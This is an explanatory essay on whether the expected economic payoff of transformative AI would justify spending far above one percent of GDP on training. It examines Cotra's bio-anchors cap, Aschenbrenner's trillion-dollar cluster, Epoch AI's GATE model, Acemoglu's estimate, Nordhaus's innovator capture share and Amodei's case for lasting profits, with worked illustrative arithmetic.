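# Whether the expected payoff of transformative AI would justify spending far above one percent of GDP

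## Where the one percent ceiling came from and what would justify exceeding it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most human labor. Developers produce AI models through training runs, in which a neural network processes a huge number of examples and adjusts itself. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that larger models and harder tasks make training more expensive. He wrote in 2021 that, if the usual patterns held, training a model to do the hardest things people do would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's wealth. A run takes place on a training cluster, which consists of the chips, their buildings and the power supply. The run lasts months, but the owner can keep using the cluster for several years.

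The cost of training transformative AI falls every year as computation gets cheaper. To predict when somebody will be able to pay it, a forecaster has to assume a spending ceiling, the most that one actor would spend on a single training run, usually expressed as a share of GDP. The best-known ceiling, one percent of the GDP of the largest economy, comes from a 2020 forecast and is now roughly $300 billion for the United States. To go far above it, a firm or state would need to expect a return that justified the extra spending and have a source for the money.

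### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set the ceiling in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated when an AI project might be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that would transform the world once many copies were running. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, divides her method into two halves. The first estimates how much computation the training would need, using the human brain and its evolution as guides. The second estimates how much computation a project could afford, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and a growing willingness to spend.

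The spending half has three inputs: $1 billion for the largest run in 2025, a doubling time of about two years after that, and the cap. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the reasoning behind each. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 required spending to double about every six months from 2020, which Cotra thought was consistent with recent growth and with what companies such as Google could afford. For later years, she used balance sheets to estimate what a large technology company could spend. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and large technology companies had market values about ten times their cash. She guessed that such a company could borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for a single risky venture, and that by 2040 it could spend hundreds of billions on a project to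 train a transformative model. With salaries, data and smaller experiments, the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the final run, which left about $100 billion for the run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes between six and seven doublings, or one every two years and a little more.

Cotra based the one percent cap on two American government megaprojects, the Manhattan Project, which she put at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo program, at about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. They averaged about 0.3 and 0.9 percent of GDP a year, and one percent is a round number close to those figures rather than one calculated from them. The growth path up to the cap is based on what companies could borrow, so neither the path nor the cap is based on an estimate of what transformative AI would be worth to the buyer.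 Once spending reaches the cap, it grows only as fast as the economy, which Cotra assumed to be 3 percent a year.

If US GDP grows 3 percent a year from $21 trillion in 2020, spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years would reach the one percent cap around 2042, at about $400 billion. Spending reaches the cap somewhat later in Cotra's model because the doubling time lengthens along the way. The cap would not reach $1 trillion until the 2070s.

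A cap of ten percent of GDP would change nothing before 2042. Spending would then keep doubling for another seven years or so, and from about 2050 the largest run would use ten times as much computation as under the lower cap. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. At those rates, a world with the lower cap would make up a factor of ten in about four years. Her estimates of the computation required also differed by some thirteen orders of magnitude from the lowest anchor to the highest. Even a large change in the cap would therefore not move her median date of 2050 very far.

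### What forecasters and critics made of the cap

The cap matters more the sooner spending reaches it. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used Cotra's threshold, put at $233 billion, and estimated when the cost of a single training run would cross it. Costs across 124 systems had grown a little over threefold a year, and extending that trend gave 2032. The author's best guess assumed much slower growth and gave 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062. A threshold ten times higher would delay the crossing by about two years on the fast trend and five on the slow one. Fortune (2024) reported another Epoch AI extrapolation, $140 billion for one run by 2030, which the institute's director, Jaime Sevilla, called naive. The magazine added that at some point the cost would become too high for any company relative to the capabilities gained, which is surely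 right but doesn't help locate that point.

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of past predictions, expected spending to stay far below the cap. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, their median forecast for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years until 2050. That implies about $300 million in 2050, when Cotra's cap would be about $500 billion. Their teams argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, that text for training was running short, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would meet the demand for bigger models without much more spending. A few argued that a national or international project might raise spending to Cotra's levels, and one forecaster thought explosive economic growth driven by AI could raise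 the ceiling arbitrarily high.

The superforecasters have been less accurate than Cotra so far. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026. By then the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Spending had reached the level that the superforecasters' median implied for 2050 about 24 years early. Cotra's forecast was too high, but her error was much smaller. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027, two years after her date. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a run in 2025 substantially larger than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. If costs keep rising about tenfold every three years, a single run will reach one percent of US GDP in the mid-2030s.

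Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend but badly off on algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year where she had assumed 30. When the computation needed for a given result falls that fast, transformative AI may arrive before anyone has to consider spending one percent of GDP on a training run, in which case the ceiling would not affect the date.

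One early reader of Cotra's draft questioned tying the cap to national GDP, since the spenders would probably be multinational companies, whose fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any national one. The reader thought that using world output instead would raise the cap by two or three doublings at most, or four to six years of spending growth at the pace Cotra assumed. Cotra answered that she had considered a share of world output, but whenever she tried it she wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination would be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation. She kept national GDP because it offered more points of reference.

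In the same exchange, Cotra doubted the method and saw room for a more detailed projection of what a firm would be willing to spend. It might start from the surplus that a transformative model would create, estimate how much of it the firm that trained the model would capture as profit, project how large the leading firm would be, and work back to what a rational firm should invest. The reader replied that the money might come from an "altruism" or "exploration" budget, in which case spending could exceed the rational amount. Cotra guessed that spending would instead fall short of it, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies might run out of capital before they had spent as much as the profit would justify.

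If she was right, the one percent cap could be a fair forecast of what firms do spend, even if a rational firm would want to spend much more. An argument that the payoff justifies more spending doesn't show that firms will spend more.

### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest training cluster would cost $1 trillion or more by about 2030. He expected it to draw 100 gigawatts, over 20 percent of US electricity production.

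He makes this estimate by extending a trend. The computation used in the largest runs had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. He put the cost of the cluster behind GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, at around $500 million. If the trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would use four orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4. Chips that give about 35 percent more computation per dollar each year would lower the cost of its cluster to something like $1 trillion. He calls these back-of-the-envelope numbers.

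Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues from revenue that the spending could be funded. OpenAI's sales had doubled in six months, to an annual rate of $2 billion in February 2024, and each tenfold increase in AI investment had so far seemed to pay off. If sales kept doubling at that pace, a large technology company would have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about the middle of 2026, and Aschenbrenner expects that such companies would then each invest many hundreds of billions. He also argues that because white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, a system that automated even a fraction of their work would pay for the computing cluster. If the commercial case fell short, a government might step in for national security reasons, and he predicts in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, that one will.

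The revenue argument is better supported than the wage argument because it makes each step depend on results from the last. The wage argument compares the cost of one cluster with the value of automating office work, and treats that value as the return on the cluster. But Aschenbrenner himself thinks it "pretty likely" that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the cognitive work people do, will need a cluster of about $100 billion or less. The trillion-dollar cluster would then be used to train and run a more capable system, or to reach artificial general intelligence if that proved harder than he expects. If $100 billion is enough to automate office work, the return on the other $900 billion has to come from something else.

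### One run, one spender and a whole economy

Cotra's one percent and Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars also refer to different kinds of spending. Writers use "spending" to mean at least three things, and a percentage of GDP means little unless it is clear which one it covers.

Cotra capped the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI calculates that cost by spreading the price of the chips over an assumed two-year working life and counting only the time the run uses them. By that method, a three-month run on a $1 trillion cluster costs an eighth of the total, or $125 billion. This is about 0.4 percent of US GDP, well under Cotra's one percent ceiling. The two forecasts therefore disagree much less about scale than "one percent" and "a trillion dollars" suggest, though they disagree a great deal about dates.

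However, a firm cannot pay for only an eighth of a cluster that has not been built. Aschenbrenner makes this point about GPT-4. People often say it cost $100 million to train, which is what renting the chips for a few months would cost. But nobody can rent one of the largest clusters in the world for three months, so the developer or its partner has to build it. The second kind of spending is therefore one actor's yearly outlay. A firm that built a $1 trillion cluster over two years would spend $500 billion a year before paying for anything else. Denain and Wu describe the final training run as the last step of a long process in which companies also use computation for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, so developing a model costs much more than the final run.

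The third kind is the whole economy's investment in AI, including the chips that serve customers. Aschenbrenner separately forecasts that it will reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, and in an Epoch AI economic model, investment in computing exceeds 10 percent of world GDP. This third kind has already passed one percent of US GDP, but it covers many firms and much besides training, so it does not show whether a single training run will reach that level. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost at most a few thousandths of one percent of US GDP.

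The definition of spending affects even assessments of Cotra's record. Astral Codex Ten defines willingness to spend as the money companies put into chips and data centers, which is closer to the second or third kind than to the kind she forecast. Her predicted growth rate can look accurate by that measure even when spending on the largest single run lags behind it.

The amount of computation that a dollar cap allows also depends on hardware prices. One commenter on Cotra's forecast noted that Nvidia charged about $33,000 for a chip that it could perhaps sell for $1,500 without a loss, and concluded that a government able to force the lower price would get 22 times as much computation for its one percent. But Aschenbrenner estimates that chips make up only about half the cost of a cluster, with the rest spent on power, buildings, cooling and networking. Even at $1,500 a chip, then, the same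 budget would buy only about twice as much computation.

### The decision rule

Cotra's suggestion, to work out what a rational firm would invest, comes down to a standard rule. Let B(C) be the expected payoff to an actor who spends C. To find it, take each possible outcome, multiply its value to that actor by its probability, add up the results, and discount them to the present, since a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now. The actor should spend a further amount ΔC as long as

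B(C + ΔC) − B(C) > ΔC.

Spending more makes sense as long as the extra payoff the spender expects, after discounting, exceeds the extra cost. Economists can also use this rule to work out what investors expect from how much they spend. In one paper, Wachter assumes that investors in AI at least break even on the last dollar, and infers from the size of actual investment that they expect productivity to rise by a factor of about 2.7.

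The left-hand side is a difference, so it includes only the value that the extra spending adds. Transformative AI might well come without this cluster, a little later, from a smaller run with better algorithms or from another firm. In that case the extra money buys earlier arrival, and the payoff is what the spender gains from having the system sooner. Arguments for enormous budgets tend to go wrong by comparing the whole value of transformative AI with the whole cost of a cluster, which makes the cluster look cheap because the value is so large.

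An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. A firm is considering a $1 trillion training cluster, about 3 percent of US GDP. Transformative AI would create $25 trillion of value a year, and the firm's capture share, the fraction of that value which goes to whoever paid for the system, is 10 percent. Building the cluster gives a 20 percent chance that transformative AI arrives two years earlier than it otherwise would. Without discounting, the expected gain in trillions of dollars is

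25 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 2 = 1,

which is exactly the cost. The firm breaks even. These figures are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and none of them is a forecast.

Only two years of income count because the firm would have had the income from the third year on anyway. Suppose instead that the firm would never get transformative AI without the cluster, and that the 20 percent is its chance of getting it with the cluster. Its share, $2.5 trillion a year continuing indefinitely, is worth $50 trillion when discounted at 5 percent, and a 20 percent chance of that is worth $10 trillion. The same cluster now has an expected return of ten times its cost. Two people could agree on the value of transformative AI and the firm's share of it, yet differ by a factor of ten over what the firm should spend, only because they disagree about what would happen without the cluster.

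If the two extra years of income begin five years after the firm pays for the cluster, and it discounts at 10 percent a year, the expected gain falls from $1 trillion to a little under $600 billion, and the firm should not build. Other uses of the cluster make building easier to justify, because the rule counts only the cost that remains after subtracting what those uses can earn. If ordinary customers would cover half the price, a 10 percent chance of the earlier arrival would be enough without discounting.

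## What automating most human labor would be worth

The $25 trillion a year in the example above was invented, but it is about the right size for a first estimate based on wages. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the total earnings of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. That is a little under half of world output, which is roughly $110 trillion. Automating half of all work, measured by pay, would save $25 trillion a year if the machines cost nothing to run.

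Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* suggests that AI could be worth trillions of dollars if it raised productivity in a significant fraction of work tasks. Even a modest gain of 10 percent across half of all paid work would be worth $2.5 trillion a year.

But the wage bill only measures what the work costs now. The gain from automating it could be much smaller or much larger.

### Falling prices and bottlenecks

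The saving from automating a task is the wage minus the cost of the machine, which isn't always low. The people replaced also have to find other useful work, or the economy will produce the same amount as before with fewer people working. Once several suppliers can do a task with AI, its price falls toward the cost of the computation. The value to society isn't lost, because customers benefit from the lower price, but suppliers won't collect $50 trillion a year for work that has become nearly free.

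A more serious problem is that tasks depend on each other. If AI did all of a hospital's paperwork instantly, the hospital could treat somewhat more patients, but it would soon run short of nurses and surgeons. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Tasks that improve quickly shrink as a share of total spending, and the slow ones limit total output. In an extreme case described by the growth economist Chad Jones, machines do 99 percent of tasks, yet labor's share of income can stay high because the machines have become so good that their work is very cheap.

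Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how much bottlenecks limit the gain. Suppose an economy spreads a fixed stock of inputs, such as workers, evenly over all its tasks, and AI then makes all but a fraction f of the tasks practically free. The inputs move to the tasks that remain, so each of those gets 1/f times as much as before. Output rises by a factor of

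f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task limits the others. The further ρ lies below zero, the tighter the bottleneck. With ρ = −1 and a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises a hundredfold: tenfold because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, and tenfold again because the automated tasks are no longer scarce.

The formula gives the following multiples of current output for other values.

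| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 50 percent | 5.8 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 90 percent | 345 | 100 | 16 |

Even with very tight bottlenecks, then, automating half of all tasks would more than double output. But the formula is based on the strong assumption that the supply of AI work on the automated tasks is unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the present input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even if every task is automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, compared with a human labor force of about 3.6 billion. The gain could also be spread over so many decades that growth in any one year would look ordinary.

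### Labor that an economy can build

The wage bill can underestimate the value of automating labor because it treats the amount of work as fixed. An economy can use its savings to build more factories, but not to make more workers. If AI can stand in for people, the economy can also use its savings to increase the supply of labor.

In a standard growth model, output is proportional to labor raised to the power of about 0.65 times capital raised to the power of about 0.35. Doubling the effective workforce would multiply output by 2^0.65, or 1.57, even with no additional buildings or ordinary machines. That would add $63 trillion a year to world output, which is more than the world's entire wage bill. If capital doubled as well, output would double.

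Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap a digital worker would have to be for world output to grow by more than 30 percent a year, which they call explosive growth. Assuming no technical progress at all, they find that growth passes that threshold if an AI system able to do one person's work costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They take an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and get a cost of about $15,000 per worker at 2023 hardware prices. The economy would have to save 20 percent of its output, as Western countries often have. If the brain needs ten times as much computation, which is also a credible estimate, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so cheaper chips would make up the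 factor of ten in a little over eight years. None of this includes the cost of robots.

Growth comes more easily if AI also does research, because extra output then pays for more research, which raises output again. But new ideas get harder to find, which weakens this feedback. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, growth keeps accelerating as long as β + 0.32 is greater than 1. Here β measures how strongly output responds to more capital (including AI workers), and 0.32 is an estimate, from American data, of how much productivity gain research still yields. If copying every factory and worker doubled output, β would be 1, well above the 0.68 required.

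"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" examines nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It also warns against placing much confidence in that estimate, which applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

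### How GATE gets from investment to output

The largest spending figure in this debate comes from *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of the world economy. In the model, a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker in charge of the whole economy, divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner knows how the economy works and chooses the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

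Spending on AI buys effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. The planner can buy more chips, fund research that improves new chips, or fund software research that makes all existing chips more useful. In the default settings that Epoch AI documents, the extra cost of a fast buildup rises with the fourth power of its pace, and the economy loses about 30 percent of its computing equipment every year.

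The planner uses part of the effective compute for training, which determines what AI can do. Below a certain threshold, bigger training runs automate nothing new. Above it, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until a run of about 10^36.5 operations automates all of them. The largest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, nearly eleven orders of magnitude fewer. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's 2020 forecast, so her very wide uncertainty also applies to GATE.

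The rest of the compute runs the trained systems. The number of digital workers on a task is the computation available for it divided by the amount needed to match one person. At the simulation's initial hardware prices, equipment to match one person would cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest. Digital and human workers then produce output together, with ρ at −0.65, and the planner reinvests some of the extra output in AI.

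Economic growth speeds up well before full automation. In the default simulation, it can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, but it doesn't pass 30 percent a year until AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them.

### The $25 trillion result

Potlogea and Ho report that GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. This is more than a hundred times the model's starting figure for actual investment in compute, $200 billion. The planner spends the money long before AI has produced much, to make full automation arrive sooner.

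Spending $25 trillion, or half a year's labor compensation, would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months, even if output never grew (ignoring discounting and the cost of running the AI). Potlogea and Ho cite a similar 2024 calculation by Sevilla and colleagues. In a report that year, Epoch AI judged that by 2030 developers could probably train a model as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, if they were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. On the same assumptions as before, an investment of $500 billion, or one percent of a year's labor compensation, would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by just under four days.

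This calculation covers the whole world, assumes that automation will succeed, and counts every benefit. GATE relaxes the last two assumptions. To represent developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, it divides the effect of research spending by ten, which barely changes investment in 2025. It then makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with even odds that it stops at 30 percent of tasks or reaches all of them. With both changes, the planner still invests about 15 percent of world output, or more than $16 trillion.

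The first change only weakly tests imperfect capture, because it applies to research on chips and software, and the planner still counts the full benefit of all the equipment it buys. A firm that kept only a tenth of the value of its whole system would have much less reason to invest. The $25 trillion is the whole world's investment in AI, not the cost of one training run.

Epoch AI itself doesn't treat the number as a forecast. Its *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, puts the planner's immediate investment at 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, and calls this an unrealistic prediction. Potlogea and Ho think it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027, as it does in the default simulation. They aren't sure why real investment is so far below the planner's, but they suggest future regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of automating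 physical work, investors' habit of following each other, and errors in the model that investors can see. Another plausible reason is that, under the default settings, the planner is certain that AI will eventually do every task. No investor knows that, and the version with uncertainty still assumes a 50 percent chance of it.

The model in the *GATE* paper leaves out many other things, including shortages of training data, competition between firms, and the difference between office work and manual work. It also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

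Outside reviewers criticized it from both sides. One, whose comments Epoch AI published, recommended the paper for an economics journal but objected to the fixed value of ρ. The relationship between people and AI will probably change as AI improves. A system that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. The reviewer thought that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy, and wanted more discussion of the new tasks that automation might create for people. The reviewer also noted that the planner ignores the harm AI might do, so investing less than the planner would isn't necessarily a mistake.

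Greenblatt made the opposite objection in *Comments from Ryan*. He thought the assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", because the model doesn't adequately account for very capable AI speeding up research or the construction of chip factories. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the outcome he considered most likely. He spent only about three hours on the review and wasn't certain which effects the model left out.

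Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from reviewers criticizing the model as both too optimistic and too cautious. This is weak support, because the reviewers object to different parts of the model and could both be right. The model could be too optimistic about investment in 2025 and too cautious about what happens once AI can do most research.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Wachter cites this as the low end of a very wide range. If Acemoglu's estimate held worldwide, the gain would be a little under $800 billion a year.

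A task-based estimate of this kind multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average saving on that work. For instance, if AI cut costs by 15 percent on 5 percent of the economy, the gain would be 0.75 percent. Making the same 5 percent of tasks free would raise the gain to between 6 and 14 percent, according to the table above. Automating half of all tasks for free would raise output by at least 130 percent, and by 480 percent with GATE's value of ρ. So most of the gap comes from how many tasks AI does and how cheaply it does them. How tight the bottlenecks are matters less until AI does nearly everything, and then it matters a great deal.

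Some of the gap also comes from comparing different quantities. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* puts estimates by Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, Epoch AI and others on a common baseline of American GDP. But Epoch's model, GATE, covers the whole world, and McKinsey's estimate is for productivity in 47 countries. More importantly, Acemoglu estimated what AI would do within ten years, whereas GATE assumes full automation is possible and is used to study how fast to pursue it. Someone could accept Acemoglu's estimate and still believe that automating most labor would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, if they thought such automation was a long way off.

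The most recent work is consistent with both views on the number of tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change from 2026 to 2030, with AI automating a growing share of cognitive work. Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. If the addition were close to half a point, two years of it would exceed Acemoglu's total for ten years. But the modest scenario assumes how far AI will get, so it can't show that his estimate is too low.

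In a recorded discussion at Epoch AI, one speaker thought that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people had expected didn't seem to exist so far. This is the impression of someone who follows the subject closely, and it applies mostly to work at a computer. GATE lets software replace people in every task, but acknowledges that much of the work would need robots or other equipment.

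The saving per task depends on what AI costs to run, and the trend in that cost favors the higher estimates. Algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed, and better algorithms generally make a system of a given ability cheaper to run as well as to train. But the largest models generally cost the most to use, as the first reviewer of GATE observed. AI might therefore save a lot on tasks it has done for years and rather little on the hardest tasks it has just learned, which would delay the gain even where automation is technically possible.

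New goods could make both estimates too low. A calculation of cost savings counts the gain from doing existing work more cheaply, so it misses the value of a drug or material that nobody could have made before. GATE misses most of this value too, because it holds technology outside AI constant. How much new goods would add depends on whether AI can come up with new ideas and on the experiments, factories and permits needed to turn those ideas into products.

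The evidence on substitution between tasks is the thinnest. GATE's ρ of −0.65 comes from estimates of how easily economies have substituted capital for labor in the past, and the *GATE* paper acknowledges that there is very little empirical evidence for this and several other important parameters. Past machines couldn't do most of what people do, so the historical figure may be too high or too low for AI that can.

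### The trillion-dollar cluster at three values

In the running example, a $1 trillion cluster gives a 20 percent chance that transformative AI arrives two years earlier, and the firm keeps 10 percent of the value. Before discounting, the firm's expected gain is therefore 4 percent of the yearly value of transformative AI (0.10 × 0.20 × 2).

A low value is Acemoglu's 0.7 percent of world output. For a middle value, three years of 10 percent growth in the world economy would leave annual output about $26 trillion higher than at 3 percent growth, close to the $25 trillion in the original example. Epoch AI's speakers had projected 10 percent growth by 2035, and expected economists to find this absurdly high and AI researchers to find it absurdly low. For a high value, three years of 30 percent growth would leave annual output about $120 trillion higher than at 3 percent growth.

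| Case | Extra output per year | Firm's expected gain from a $1 trillion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.8 trillion | $0.03 trillion |
| Middle | $26 trillion | $1.04 trillion |
| High | $120 trillion | $4.8 trillion |

The firm loses nearly all its money in the low case, roughly breaks even in the middle one and earns almost five times its cost in the high one. In the low case, AI turns out not to be transformative. If the firm gave the low case a probability of 70 percent, the middle 20 percent and the high 10 percent, the average value would be about $18 trillion a year and the expected gain about $0.7 trillion, too little to justify the cluster. Two thirds of that gain would come from the high case, even though the firm thinks it unlikely. Small changes in the probability of explosive growth would therefore affect the decision more than any refinement of Acemoglu's estimate.

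The table also treats the extra output as a fixed yearly sum, which understates the benefit to society when growth continues. An economy that begins growing at 10 percent a year two years sooner stays about 14 percent larger than it would have been for as long as the fast growth lasts. At 30 percent growth, it stays about 59 percent larger. But people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. In GATE's default settings, a dollar of consumption counts for only about 37 cents once consumption per person has doubled, yet the planner still invests a quarter of world output.

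## How much of that value the spender would keep

The planner in GATE counts a dollar of benefit the same whether it goes to a shareholder or a hospital patient, while a firm counts only what it can charge for. Suppose AI does $100 worth of office work using $3 of computation, and competition holds the price at $5. The customer gains $95 and the firm gains $2. The firm keeps about 2 percent of the $97 total gain, and it still has to recover the cost of training the model.

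The running example used an assumed capture share of 10 percent. The firm's expected gain is proportional to this share, so an error in it changes the gain as much as the same percentage error in the value of transformative AI.

### Nordhaus's two percent

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. Customers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices.

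Nordhaus didn't follow individual inventions. If an innovation cuts the cost of making something and the price falls just as much, the innovator has kept nothing. If the price stays where it was, the innovator has kept the whole saving. He assumed that innovators start with some fraction of each saving and that imitation then wears it away, and he used data on productivity and profits to estimate the size of that fraction. It came to about 7 percent at the start, and he judged that it shrank by about 20 percent a year. Compared with a saving that lasts forever, the innovator's share is then

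0.07 × r / (r + 0.20),

where r is the discount rate. At r = 9 percent, this gives his 2.2 percent. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

With a 2 percent share, the expected gain from the trillion-dollar cluster, in trillions of dollars, is

25 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 2 = 0.2,

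or a fifth of its cost. To break even, transformative AI would have to be worth $125 trillion a year, which is more than the world now produces.

But 2 percent is an average over an innovation's whole life, and the example is about a two-year lead. If rivals will have their own systems by a fixed date, the cluster gives the firm two extra years when its share is highest. If that share is 7 percent in the first year and 5.6 percent in the second, the expected gain is $0.63 trillion. If rivals instead start copying only once the firm's system exists, the cluster brings the same declining profits forward by two years, and the firm gains only the interest. The average also covers many innovations that nobody could patent or hide, so it may be too low for a product that costs billions to imitate.

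### Amodei's case for lasting profits

In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, how AI developers would ever make money. Amodei expects three or perhaps four leading firms, as in cloud computing, because a newcomer would need something like $100 billion and a lot of rare expertise, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. He calls the outcome a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce, knowing that extra output lowers the price. Profits shrink as firms enter, but they don't fall to zero.

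In the simplest textbook version, with n identical firms and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, each firm's profit is

2 / (n + 1)²

of the value that the product would create if everyone could buy it at cost. That is 12.5 percent for each of three firms and 8 percent for each of four, close to the 10 percent in the running example. It takes nine firms to bring the share down to Nordhaus's 2 percent. These are profits before the cost of training, and they depend on firms competing over quantity. If firms with spare chips undercut each other on interchangeable models, two rivals are enough to push the price down to cost. Cournot's version suits AI better while computing capacity is short, since firms have to order it a year or two ahead. Amodei also thinks that AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do, which would help firms keep their prices up.

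He illustrates the accounts with invented figures. A firm pays $100 billion a year for computation. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to train new models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. He expects firms to use roughly half of their computation for training. If they used all of it, they would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for the next year's computation. If they stopped training, customers would leave for better models.

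Amodei explains the losses of AI companies with another hypothetical example. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion in revenue and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But the firm also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year even though each model is profitable. He expects the companies to show a profit once their training budgets stop growing so fast.

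Patel objected that a firm that stopped training would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. If so, the model in Amodei's example would not recover its training cost, despite its high margin on each sale. After running costs, it earns $3 billion a year, or $0.5 billion in two months, which is half of what it cost to train. It would have to hold its price for four months to break even.

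Evidence from early 2026 supports part of this account. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and the company added a few billion more in January 2026. This growth shows that customers will pay for AI, but it doesn't show how much of the value the firm keeps, because revenue can also grow tenfold in a business that sells close to cost. Amodei described current gross margins, which exclude the cost of training, as very positive, though he is a chief executive who needs investors. He also accepted Patel's point that the three leading firms weren't making a profit. The industry hadn't reached the part of his account that would justify a trillion-dollar cluster, in which training costs level off and profits are healthy.

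### What would raise or lower the share

Better algorithms make it hard to keep prices high. At their recent rate of improvement, work that takes $9 of computation today would take $1 in two years. Unless those improvements stay secret, a rival can soon offer last year's abilities for much less. Patel thinks few technologies spread as fast as AI algorithms do.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run, limit what other firms can charge. If a customer values the best model's work at $100 and a free model's at $90, and both cost the same to run, the owner of the better model can charge at most $10 above the running cost. However valuable AI becomes, the owner's share of that value depends on how far its model is ahead of the free one.

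Charging by results could raise the share the spender keeps. Amodei contrasts advice to restart a computer, worth a dollar or a few cents, with advice to a drug company on how to change a molecule, which could be worth tens of millions of dollars. A firm that priced each answer by its value would keep much more than one that priced both by length, but it could do this only if the drug company couldn't get the same advice from another AI firm.

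Scarce computing power also protects profits. Even a free model needs chips to run, so when chips are short, their owners can charge more than cost whichever model they run. A firm with a trillion-dollar cluster would benefit, but scarcity would also raise the price of its cluster. The chipmaker collects part of the gain in advance, as Nvidia does by pricing its chips far above its own costs.

A firm could also keep its best model to itself. Patel suggested that if banks and drug companies were slow to buy, the AI could start its own companies, and the developer would earn the profit on the final product. One limit is that a developer may lack the resources to enter an industry. Amodei said Anthropic launched a coding tool because its own programmers used it every day and could tell what needed fixing, but it didn't launch a drug company because it had none of the resources for one. The owners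 of laboratories and factories would also want a share of the profit.

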